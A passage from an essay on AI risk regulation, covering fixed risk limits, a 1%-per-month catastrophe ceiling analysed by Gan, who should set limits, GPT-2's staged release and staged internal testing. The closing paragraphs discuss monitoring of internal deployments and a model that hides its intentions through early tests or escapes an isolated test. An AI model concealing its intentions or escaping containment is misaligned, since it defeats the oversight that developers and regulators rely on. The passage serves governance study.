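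Fixed limits can also do harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that always eliminating the worst case, a tempting rule when nobody can estimate the probabilities, can impose high costs, create new risks or sacrifice very large benefits. Winter and Bullock argue, for example, that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept coal and gas plants running, and that the resulting air pollution has killed hundreds of thousands of people. They add that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. A government that treated every remote chance of disaster as decisive could therefore find reasons both to forbid AI and to speed up its development.

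For that reason, the limits should be few and cover only outcomes from which people could not recover. Discrimination by recruitment software is serious, but a company can correct it and compensate the victims, so revisable rules suit it better.

Rowell and Wiener also warn that people react to regulation, sometimes by getting around it. A developer might train many models just below a threshold, or move its riskiest tests to another country. They recommend preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it. Vaccine stockpiles and offline copies of hospital records can make an otherwise terminal error survivable, even though they don't make a dangerous model safer. This allows more of the problem to be handled by trial and error.

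### Who sets the limits

Someone has to choose a number for any limit on risk. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has suggested as an example that no company should run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in any month, as judged by independent assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's analysis of such proposals, shows how demanding the assessors' job would be under such a rule.

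Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe every month is less cautious than it sounds. A company that did so would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and 26% within two and a half years. If three companies did so independently, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe within two and a half years would be about 60%.

Gan studies a period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, below a ceiling close to 1%. It also promises to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. At full speed the period would last 18 months, so the developer has at most 30 months to complete it.

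In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so the research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the estimated rate, this would take at least 17 months with every computer working on safety. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as estimated. Otherwise, the regulator has to allow more risk or more delay.

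Much could be gained if the promises held. Under one policy in the same scenario, the developer at first works only on safety, then repeats its normal development path with the larger supply of computers it has by then. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. An assessor could not distinguish a developer running a monthly risk of 0.9% from one running 3%.

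Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on estimated risk. An inspector can check whether a test network has a connection to the internet, whether monitors are running, or whether a company has used its computers to train a stronger model during a pause. But such limits guard only against the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. A regulator could use risk estimates to decide where to set limits on actions, even though the estimates are too imprecise to serve as enforceable limits themselves.

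A legislature should name the outcomes to prevent and say how cautious officials must be, since both are political choices. An independent body with access to the models and the test results can turn those decisions into limits on particular actions. Developers should supply evidence and propose changes, but they should not set their own limits, because they could loosen them when a release is due.

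Tightening a limit should also be easier than loosening one. Officials can relax a limit they tightened by mistake after developers lose some months of sales, but loosening one by mistake may cause harm that cannot be undone. Officials could tighten a limit at once on a credible warning, subject to a prompt review, and loosen it only on evidence gathered under the existing limit. This would frustrate developers, and some of their complaints would be justified, so the tighter limit should expire unless the review confirms it.

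### Does staged release help?

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first and widens access as results come in. OpenAI tried this with published weights in 2019. It thought people might misuse its language model GPT-2 to write fake news or spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

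OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 gave outside researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. However, two recent graduates announced their own copy of the full model in August, before OpenAI released it. Waiting has less value if somebody else will soon take the same irreversible step. Researchers could also learn from each version only what a model of that size could do, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn any version once it was out.

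If a developer offers a new model only through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, it can see how people try to misuse the model and stop them. This doesn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so testers would also have to retrain the model during that period to see how dangerous they can make it. The developer gives up little by waiting, because it can still publish the weights later but can never take them back once it has.

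None of this helps with harm that happens before release, which is when most of the damage at Hugging Face occurred. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Releasing a model more slowly doesn't make it less dangerous to train or to test for the first time. To address these dangers, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold has called for "greater visibility into internal deployments".

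The stages would therefore have to begin inside the company. A developer could test unfinished versions during training and stop if an ability grew faster than expected. It could first test the finished model on computers with no outside connection, then allow access to a few harmless websites, and only later let the model use ordinary tools. People outside the project team would read the monitors' records from each stage before the next began. This takes time, and an isolated test cannot show everything a model would do with real tools and people.

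Internal stages work if a dangerous model gives a sign of trouble before it has enough access to do lasting harm. They would fail against a model that could hide its intentions through every early stage or escape from the first isolated test. A developer that thinks this is a real possibility has to decide before training whether to build the model, and can rely only on theory and on what weaker models have done.
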